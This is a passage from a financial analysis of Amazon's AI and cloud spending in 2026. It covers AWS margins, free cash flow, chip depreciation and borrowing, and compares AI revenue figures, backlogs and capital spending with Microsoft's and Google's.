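| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's capital spending | $43.2 billion | $53.1 billion | $75.9 billion |
| Amazon's free cash flow over the past 12 months | $1.2 billion | –$7.6 billion | –$42.4 billion |
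| AWS's operating profit | $14.2 billion | $16.6 billion | $17.8 billion |
| AWS's operating margin | 38% | 39% | 39% |

Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion of cash in the year to September, up 29% from a year earlier. That would have more than covered its capital spending in 2025, but it spent $210.7 billion in the twelve months to September. As a result, free cash flow was negative, compared with a positive $14.8 billion a year earlier.

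Amazon spent $172.2 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, which leaves about $48 billion for the fourth if it keeps to its $220 billion forecast. That would be a drop of more than a third from the third quarter. Jassy kept the forecast in October but said spending would rise again in 2027, so any drop would probably be brief.

#### Are AWS's margins holding up?

AWS's operating margin has risen by about four percentage points in a year of heavy spending, from about 35% in the third quarter of 2025. A $600 million accounting gain on energy contracts, most of which went to AWS, slightly raised the second quarter's margin, which would otherwise have been about 38%.

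These margins are good evidence that the equipment already in service is profitable overall. They are weaker evidence about the equipment Amazon has bought since, because depreciation starts only when an asset goes into service. At the example's rate of $15 a year for every $100 spent, a $220 billion budget would eventually add about $33 billion to Amazon's yearly depreciation. AWS's third-quarter operating profit was equivalent to $71 billion a year. AWS can absorb the extra depreciation only if its sales keep growing quickly.

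Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan noted in July that many people had assumed AI would be less profitable than AWS's other services, at least at first. Olsavsky replied that AWS's margin would fluctuate but did not give a margin for AI.

In October, Jassy said AI's margins were improving rapidly despite expensive memory and rising depreciation, according to Millward. Outsiders can't check his claim that AI compares favorably with the core business at a similar stage, because AWS did not publish its profits in its early years. Even if AI is ahead of early AWS, it could still be much less profitable than the core business is now.

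#### Why did the shares fall in October?

Amazon's shares fell again after it reported its third-quarter results on October 29. They initially dropped 5% in after-hours trading (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*), and the decline later passed 7% (Bishop, 2026, *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*).

D'Innocenzio and Herrera both linked the fall to worries about AI spending. Investors were not reacting to weak cloud demand, since AWS's sales had beaten analysts' expectations, but other parts of the report were disappointing. Amazon earned $1.89 a share, less than the $1.97 analysts expected. Advertising grew only 12%, and Amazon's forecast for holiday-quarter operating profit was below analysts' predictions.

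Part of the weakness came from Amazon moving its Prime Day sale from the third quarter to the second in most large countries. Investors were also nervous before the results came out. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had reported the day before that it was using up more cash, and D'Innocenzio wrote that its stock "plummeted" on the day of Amazon's announcement.

The slower advertising growth also matters for AI because Amazon's stores and advertising help pay for its data centers. A bad year in those businesses would leave Amazon with a larger cash shortfall.

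### How convincing is the case against the spending?

#### Will the chips last long enough?

If Amazon overestimates how long its chips will last, its profits will look too high at first. Suppose the company in the example spreads the cost of its servers over six years, but they become useless after three. It reports about $12 of profit a year, or $37 in total, and then has to write off the $35 of server value still on its books. Had it assumed three years from the start, it would have reported less than $1 of profit a year.

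AWS's older chips have stayed in demand so far. According to 鲍, Jassy said in October that short-term rentals of an earlier generation of Trainium cost more than in the first half of the year. He also said the backlog for older Graviton machines had doubled in a quarter, even though a newer version was available.

This is encouraging, but it comes from a period when AWS couldn't supply everyone, and customers who can't get the newest chips will pay for older ones. A better test will come when new chips are plentiful, or when the first large five-year contracts end. Jassy also says AWS has a record of extending the lives of its servers and recovering their cost sooner. He has not published the figures, and much of that experience comes from ordinary servers, which may not become outdated as quickly as AI chips.

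#### Can Amazon afford to borrow?

Amazon's $42.4 billion free cash flow deficit doesn't include its investments in Anthropic and OpenAI. It invested $10 billion in Anthropic in the first half of 2026 and agreed to invest an initial $15 billion in OpenAI. If Amazon paid the full $15 billion in cash by September, its total shortfall was about $67 billion.

Colin Sebastian of Baird asked in July where the money for the next few years would come from. Olsavsky said Amazon had issued debt in 2026 and had "a lot of options", but gave no plan.

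For now, Amazon can easily afford to borrow on this scale. If it borrowed the whole $67 billion at 5%, it would pay about $3.4 billion a year in interest, compared with operating profit of about $104.5 billion over the twelve months to September. Jassy said in October that Amazon could fund its plan.

The risk is that Amazon would have to borrow like this every year. It would owe the same amount even if AI revenue disappointed, and the best time to raise money is before investors doubt the spending. A shortfall of one or two years would be a minor problem for a company this profitable, but one that kept growing until 2030 would be much more serious.

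#### Could Amazon build too much?

Herrera reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centers. If all four have overestimated demand, they will have empty capacity at the same time and may cut prices to fill it. AWS's customers might then want to renegotiate their contracts or leave when the contracts expire.

Jassy's own description of demand gives some reason for caution. In July he compared it to a barbell. At one end are AI developers, which use enormous amounts of computing. At the other are companies that use AI for specific jobs such as customer service and fraud detection. In the middle is the software that companies already run their businesses on, most of which uses little AI so far.

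He expects this middle group to become the largest source of demand, but said he didn't know whether its demand would grow as steeply as that of AI developers had. Amazon will probably need demand from this group to grow to fill the data centers it is building, because it can't rely on a few developers to fill them for 30 years.

Amazon's best protection against weak demand is that it buys servers later than buildings. Jassy said that AWS can see customer demand before it orders servers, and won't buy them if the demand isn't there. In the example, AWS could stop after spending $30 on the building and keep the other $70. The empty data center would be expensive, but AWS could fill it later.

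This flexibility may be more limited in practice. Jassy said in April that Amazon had worked with suppliers to secure a significant amount of memory in advance. If those agreements oblige Amazon to buy the memory, it can't cancel all of its planned spending when demand weakens.

Jassy said in October that AWS owns most of its capacity or holds it on long leases. He estimated that cloud companies that rent from specialist AI providers (neoclouds) have operating margins about 35 percentage points lower. That makes owning data centers far more profitable while demand is strong, but if demand falls, Amazon will still have the buildings, while a company renting for a short time can stop renting.

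## How does the figure compare with what Microsoft and Google report?

In April 2026, Microsoft's published AI run rate was more than $37 billion, about two and a half times Amazon's figure of more than $15 billion. Google does not appear to have published a dollar total for its AI revenue.

The AI revenue totals that Amazon and Microsoft have published probably measure different things. Microsoft's total seems to include subscriptions to AI office software, and around 70% of it may come from OpenAI. Total cloud sales are a fairer comparison. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS was still larger than Google Cloud or Microsoft's Azure but was growing more slowly than either.

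Microsoft's fiscal year starts in July, so its third quarter of fiscal 2026 covers the same three months as Amazon's first quarter. On its April 29 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) gave the figures in the right-hand column.

| January to March 2026 | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| AI run rate | Over $15 billion | Over $37 billion |
| What the AI figure covers | AWS's AI services | Microsoft's whole "AI business" |
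| AI growth on a year earlier | Triple-digit percentage | 123% |
| Cloud sales | $37.6 billion | $54.5 billion, including office software |
| Cloud growth on a year earlier | 28% | 29% |
| Backlog | $364 billion | $627 billion |
| Capital spending | $43.2 billion | $31.9 billion |

### How has Microsoft's AI figure grown?

Microsoft began publishing an AI total about a year and a half before Amazon. On its October 2024 call, Microsoft (2024) told investors that its AI business would pass a $10 billion run rate in the next quarter, faster than any of the company's earlier businesses had.

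| Announced | AI run rate | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Over $10 billion, expected the next quarter | – |
| January 2025 | Over $13 billion | 175% |
| April 2026 | Over $37 billion | 123% |

Microsoft seems to have published no new total between January 2025 and April 2026. It gave none in July 2026, and AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, doesn't list one. The $37 billion therefore appears to be Microsoft's latest figure, and there is no Microsoft total for the quarter in which AWS passed $25 billion.

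Microsoft's reported growth of 123% to $37 billion implies a run rate of about $16.6 billion in early 2025. AWS, at $15 billion, was roughly a year behind on the headline numbers.

The gap may have narrowed since. Microsoft's AI revenue grew by an average of 22% a quarter in the year to March. At that pace, its run rate would have reached about $45 billion in the second quarter, or 1.8 times AWS's $25 billion, down from 2.5 times. But Microsoft's growth could have sped up, as AWS's did.

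Microsoft used to publish how much AI added to Azure's growth. In the quarter to September 2024, Azure's sales grew 33% from a year earlier. AI contributed about 12 percentage points of that, or about 36% of the growth. The estimates for AWS suggest that AI supplied 23% to 33% of its growth in the year to March 2026, so AI may have accounted for a larger share of Azure's growth 18 months earlier.

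Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported in October that Microsoft no longer disclosed AI's contribution to Azure, so outsiders now know less about AI's role in Azure's growth than they did in 2024.

### What does Microsoft count as AI?

The best description of Microsoft's AI figure comes from that October 2024 call, when an analyst asked where revenue from running AI models would appear. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the coming $10 billion was "all inference". Its finance chief, Amy Hood, described it as coming from "inference and our apps".

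The apps include Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel and other office programs, and GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code. Nadella named both as sources of the demand. So the figure includes software sold per user as well as Azure's computing services.

Nadella also said that Microsoft was turning away most customers who wanted to rent AI chips to train their own models. Microsoft had more than enough demand for inference, and he thought many of the customers it turned away were technology companies spending investors' money. AWS, by contrast, rents chips to AI developers for training and probably counts the rent as AI revenue. Microsoft's 2024 figure therefore seems to have included office software that AWS didn't sell, but little revenue from renting out chips for training.

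Nadella and Hood gave the $37 billion figure in April 2026 without defining it again. Microsoft may have kept the 2024 definition, or it may have added other kinds of revenue as its business changed.

It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's spending Microsoft counts. ChatGPT was running on Azure in 2024, and answering its users' questions is inference, so what OpenAI paid for that computing would fit Nadella's description, but what it paid to train new models would not.

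### How much of Microsoft's figure comes from OpenAI?

Unlike Amazon, Microsoft publishes how much revenue it gets from its largest AI developer. Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the fiscal year to June 2026, according to its annual filing (Prior, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, 2026). That includes Microsoft's agreed share of OpenAI's revenue. In the next quarter, Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI, or about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue (Bishop, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, 2026).

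A yearly total can't be compared directly with a run rate from one quarter. But if OpenAI's payments grew steadily, the two published figures imply growth of about 24% a quarter:

| Quarter | Revenue from OpenAI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $4.2 billion | Estimate |
| October to December 2025 | $5.3 billion | Estimate |
| January to March 2026 | $6.5 billion | Estimate |
| April to June 2026 | $8.1 billion | Estimate |
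| July to September 2026 | $10 billion | Microsoft's filing |

The estimate for January to March is equivalent to $26 billion a year. If Microsoft counted all of that as AI revenue, it would make up 70% of the $37 billion.

*"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an analysis of Microsoft's filings that found the same share, and it calls the dependence an enormous risk. On its July call, Microsoft (2026) instead emphasized to investors that nearly 90% of its $214 billion in cloud revenue for the year came from customers other than frontier model companies, which develop the most advanced AI.

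The 11% and 70% figures can both be right because they are shares of different totals. The $24.1 billion from OpenAI is 11% of Microsoft's cloud revenue but could be most of its AI revenue. The 11% is more relevant to an investor worried about Microsoft as a whole, while the 70% is more relevant to a comparison with AWS's AI business.

OpenAI shows no sign yet of falling behind on its bills. It owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June and $7.2 billion at the end of September, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). On the estimates above, each amount is a little under 75% of Microsoft's quarterly revenue from OpenAI.

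AWS depends on a large developer too, since Anthropic probably supplied between a quarter and two-thirds of AWS's AI revenue in the first quarter. So neither company's total is a good measure of how much ordinary businesses spend on AI.

### What happens if Copilot is taken out?

We can make Microsoft's figure more comparable to Amazon's by subtracting the revenue from its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft has not published that revenue, but in April it had more than 20 million paid seats for the product, which it launched for businesses at a list price of $30 per user per month. Large customers usually pay less, so the table also shows two lower, illustrative prices.

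| Average monthly price per seat | Yearly revenue from 20 million seats | Microsoft's AI run rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $7.2 billion | $29.8 billion |
| $20 | $4.8 billion | $32.2 billion |
| $15 | $3.6 billion | $33.4 billion |

Even with office software counted at full list price, the rest of Microsoft's AI business was about twice the size of AWS's. Office software therefore explains only a small part of the difference between Microsoft's $37 billion and AWS's $15 billion.

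The adjustment is approximate, with errors in both directions. Removing all of Microsoft 365 Copilot takes out slightly too much, because AWS sells its own office assistant, Quick. But the adjustment leaves in revenue from AI in other Microsoft business software that has no AWS equivalent. GitHub Copilot stays in because AWS sells a competing product, Kiro.

Removing the largest AI developer from each company's figure changes the result much more. Without $26 billion from OpenAI and $3.6 billion to $7.2 billion from Copilot, Microsoft would have had a run rate of about $4 billion to $7 billion. Without Anthropic, AWS would have had about $5 billion to $11 billion, so it might have been selling at least as much AI computing as Microsoft to customers other than OpenAI and Anthropic.

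But this depends on Microsoft counting all of OpenAI's payments in its AI figure, and Microsoft hasn't disclosed whether it does. If it counted only half, the remainder would be $17 billion to $20 billion, well above AWS's, and the ranking would reverse.

#### Does a sale count the same at both companies?

The companies may also record different amounts for similar sales. Microsoft can probably record the full price of OpenAI's models sold through Azure (gross revenue), while AWS probably records only its fee on sales of Claude through Bedrock (net revenue).

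If so, $100 spent on GPT through Azure adds about six times as much to Microsoft's AI revenue as $100 spent on Claude through Bedrock adds to AWS's. This comparison leaves out any rent Anthropic pays AWS for the machines that run Claude.

### What does Google publish instead of an AI total?

Google has mostly described its AI sales in percentages. In October 2025, for example, its parent company, Alphabet, announced that revenue from products built on Google's generative AI models had grown by more than 200% in a year. That means the revenue more than tripled, but Alphabet didn't give the starting amount, so it could have risen from $1 billion to over $3 billion or from $5 billion to over $15 billion.

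Google also publishes how many tokens its models process. Its largest totals include tokens from Google's own products, such as Search, whose users don't pay by the token. This makes those totals an even weaker guide to cloud revenue than Bedrock's token counts.

Google rents its AI chips, called TPUs, through its cloud and also sells them to outside customers, which makes the figures even harder to compare. If Google counts those sales as cloud revenue, a quarter with large chip sales could inflate its run rate. Outside sales of Trainium could inflate Amazon's in the same way.

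Google Cloud's total sales are easier to interpret. They rose 103% in the third quarter of 2026, according to a report in the trade publication CRN that Millward links to in his article on Amazon's results. Sales were $15.2 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so this growth implies about $31 billion. The report's headline also mentions "extraordinary demand" for TPUs.

Google Cloud's total includes Google Workspace, the business subscription to Gmail, Docs and other office software, so it isn't perfectly comparable with AWS either. But office subscriptions are unlikely to have doubled in a year, so AI and other computing probably explain most of the increase.

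Anthropic probably accounts for some of Google Cloud's growth, since it also rents computing from Google. It spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If half of that went to Google, that amount would be less than a third of the roughly $15.6 billion that Google Cloud added in a year, even if Anthropic had paid Google nothing the year before. Most of the growth would then have come from other customers, unless Anthropic also bought a lot of chips outright.

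### Which comparisons hold up?

Total cloud sales are more reliable for comparison than AI revenue because all three companies report them in their accounts. In October, Microsoft reported Azure's quarterly revenue for the first time. It was $33.2 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). Until then, outsiders usually had to compare AWS with "Microsoft Cloud", a much larger total that includes Microsoft 365 subscriptions.

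The next table covers the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft's growth rates and backlog come from its *FY27 Q1* release. A dash means the table gives no figure, but in Google's column, the company may still have published one.

| July to September 2026 | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest AI run rate | Over $25 billion, from July | Over $37 billion, from April | – |
| What the AI figure covers | AWS's AI services | "AI business", apparently with Copilot | – |
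| AI growth on a year earlier | Triple-digit percentage, from July | 123%, from April | – |
| Cloud sales | $46.0 billion | $33.2 billion for Azure | About $31 billion |
| Cloud growth on a year earlier | 39% | 48% | 103% |
| Cloud sales added in a year | $13.0 billion | $10.8 billion | About $15.6 billion |
| Backlog | $578 billion | $677 billion | – |
| Capital spending | $75.9 billion | $45.2 billion | – |

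Azure grew faster than AWS but added less revenue, because it started from a smaller base. It would have had to grow by 58% to match the $13.0 billion that AWS added. So the revenue gap between them, in dollars, was wider this quarter than a year before.

Google Cloud added more revenue than AWS from a base less than half as large, so AWS's size can't explain the gap in growth. Some of Google's increase may be one-time chip sales, but those sales would have to total about $2.6 billion to bring its increase down to AWS's.

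Revenue from the broader Microsoft Cloud grew more than AWS's in dollar terms. Microsoft reported just over $49 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and the figure was $63.9 billion a year later, an increase of about $15 billion. Some of that increase came from office software, so it isn't evidence that Microsoft was selling more cloud computing.

#### How much does OpenAI affect Azure's growth?

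OpenAI's spending might account for much of Azure's lead over AWS in percentage growth. By the estimates above, OpenAI's quarterly payments to Microsoft rose by about $5.8 billion in the year to September. If that whole increase went to Azure, OpenAI was responsible for more than half of Azure's $10.8 billion increase in sales, and Azure's sales to everyone else grew by about 28%.

The real figure is probably somewhat higher than 28%, because Microsoft may record OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments outside Azure. The same adjustment isn't possible for AWS, because Anthropic's payments to it are unknown. Removing Anthropic would lower AWS's growth too, so the 28% isn't comparable with AWS's full 39%.

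Other customers have also been spending more on AI through Microsoft. Revenue from its Foundry service, which resembles Bedrock, more than tripled in the year to September, according to AlphaSense. Microsoft didn't give the dollar amount, so Foundry's growth, like Google's percentages, can't be compared directly with Amazon's $15 billion.

#### Does faster growth mean that customers prefer one cloud?

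Growth rates partly measure how quickly each company can install equipment. Microsoft has been short of capacity too, and in April it expected the shortage to last at least through 2026. Hood attributed Azure's better-than-expected growth in the second quarter partly to getting more work out of existing chips and opening new capacity sooner. Customers bought the extra capacity quickly.

Microsoft added about a gigawatt of capacity in each of the first two quarters of 2026 and plans to roughly double its total in two years. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts in 2025, also about a gigawatt a quarter, and has a similar plan. The companies may measure capacity differently, but they appear to be building at about the same pace.

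So the unserved demand Jassy describes doesn't show that customers prefer AWS to its competitors. Some of the customers AWS turned away may have tried Microsoft and found that it was short of capacity too. A company's growth would be better evidence of preference if its rivals had spare capacity.

### Can the backlogs be compared?

Microsoft's backlog, which it calls commercial remaining performance obligation, is larger than the $578 billion Amazon reports for AWS alone, but it includes business contracts for office software as well as Azure.

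The gap between Microsoft's backlog and AWS's shrank from $263 billion in March to $99 billion in September. Microsoft's backlog rose from $627 billion to $677 billion over that period, while AWS's rose from $364 billion to $578 billion. Anthropic's contract probably accounted for about half of AWS's increase.

Microsoft's backlog fell from $678 billion to $677 billion in the third quarter, even though the company signed a large new Azure commitment. New commercial bookings were 12% lower than a year before, mainly because that earlier quarter included very large Azure contracts, according to AlphaSense. A few very large deals can distort backlog growth at either company.

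OpenAI accounts for a large part of Microsoft's backlog. In October 2025 it agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, dasTECHNO reported. Microsoft has also published enough to set a minimum for OpenAI's share in March 2026:

- The total backlog had grown 99% in a year, so it was about $315 billion in March 2025.
- Without OpenAI, it had grown 26%. Even if none of the $315 billion was OpenAI's, everyone else's contracts came to at most $397 billion in March 2026.
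- OpenAI therefore accounted for at least $230 billion of the $627 billion, or 37%.

This is close to the 43% of AWS's third-quarter backlog that Anthropic's minimum and OpenAI's first two commitments would represent. Amazon and Microsoft both rely heavily on a few AI developers for future sales, and OpenAI's commitments appear in both backlogs. If OpenAI couldn't pay, both companies would have trouble at the same time.

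Microsoft also said in October that it expected to record about 30% of its backlog, or roughly $203 billion, as revenue within a year. That makes its backlog a better guide to short-term revenue than Amazon's, though much of that revenue will come from ordinary software contracts.

### Can the spending be compared?

Amazon's capital spending was 68% higher than Microsoft's in the third quarter, partly because Amazon also buys warehouses, robots and satellites. The two companies also use different rules to calculate their totals.

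Amazon's figure is the cash it paid, while Microsoft's also includes *finance leases*. These are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases, so the company records most of the cost at the start. They made up $7.4 billion of Microsoft's $45.2 billion in the third quarter. Microsoft paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment, about half as much as Amazon.

Microsoft leaves ordinary rental agreements, called *operating leases*, out of capital spending. Whether a lease counts as an operating lease or a finance lease depends partly on how long the company expects the building to last. A 15-year lease on a building expected to last 15 years covers the building's whole life, so it counts as a finance lease. If the company expects the building to last 25 years, the same lease covers only 60% of its life and may count as an operating lease.

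In July 2026, Microsoft raised the expected life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25. Its spending forecast for the calendar year fell from $190 billion to $175 billion, although it hadn't changed its investment plans. A reader who saw only the two forecasts could easily have concluded that Microsoft was becoming more cautious about AI.

By October, Microsoft's spending forecast for 2026 was about $170 billion, compared with Amazon's $220 billion. Bishop noted that Microsoft's third-quarter spending was below the $50 billion or more it had expected. Some of the capacity Microsoft rents from other companies was also late. Microsoft expects spending to speed up in the first half of 2027, so its lower total for 2026 isn't good evidence that it doubts the demand.

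These comparisons include Google's spending only as part of a joint forecast of more than $700 billion for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Subtracting Amazon's and Microsoft's shares leaves more than $300 billion for Alphabet and Meta together, with no breakdown between them.

### Do analysts agree on what the results mean?

Analysts on the same Microsoft call in April drew different lessons from the industry's results. Brent Thill of the investment bank Jefferies pointed out that Microsoft, Google and Amazon had all reported higher margins that night, and asked what investors were missing when they assumed that AI would be expensive to provide. Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein told Hood that investors were nervous because capital spending was growing so much faster than revenue.

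Thill's point needs some qualification, because although Microsoft's overall operating margin had risen slightly, to 46%, the gross margin on its cloud business had fallen to 66%, from 71% in the quarter to September 2024. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. Hood attributed the decline from a year earlier to AI investment, partly offset by efficiency gains. Microsoft was protecting its overall profit by holding down other costs, including staffing.

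AWS's operating margin was 39% in the third quarter, compared with 53% for Microsoft Cloud. This doesn't show which company earns more from AI, because Microsoft's figure includes established office software that is probably much more profitable than renting out computers.

Hood told Thill that Microsoft's AI margins were better than its cloud margins had been at the same stage. Jassy has made almost the same claim about AWS. Hood said Microsoft can use its partners' technology free of charge "for a long time", an advantage that could help explain its margins. But neither company has published an operating margin for AI.
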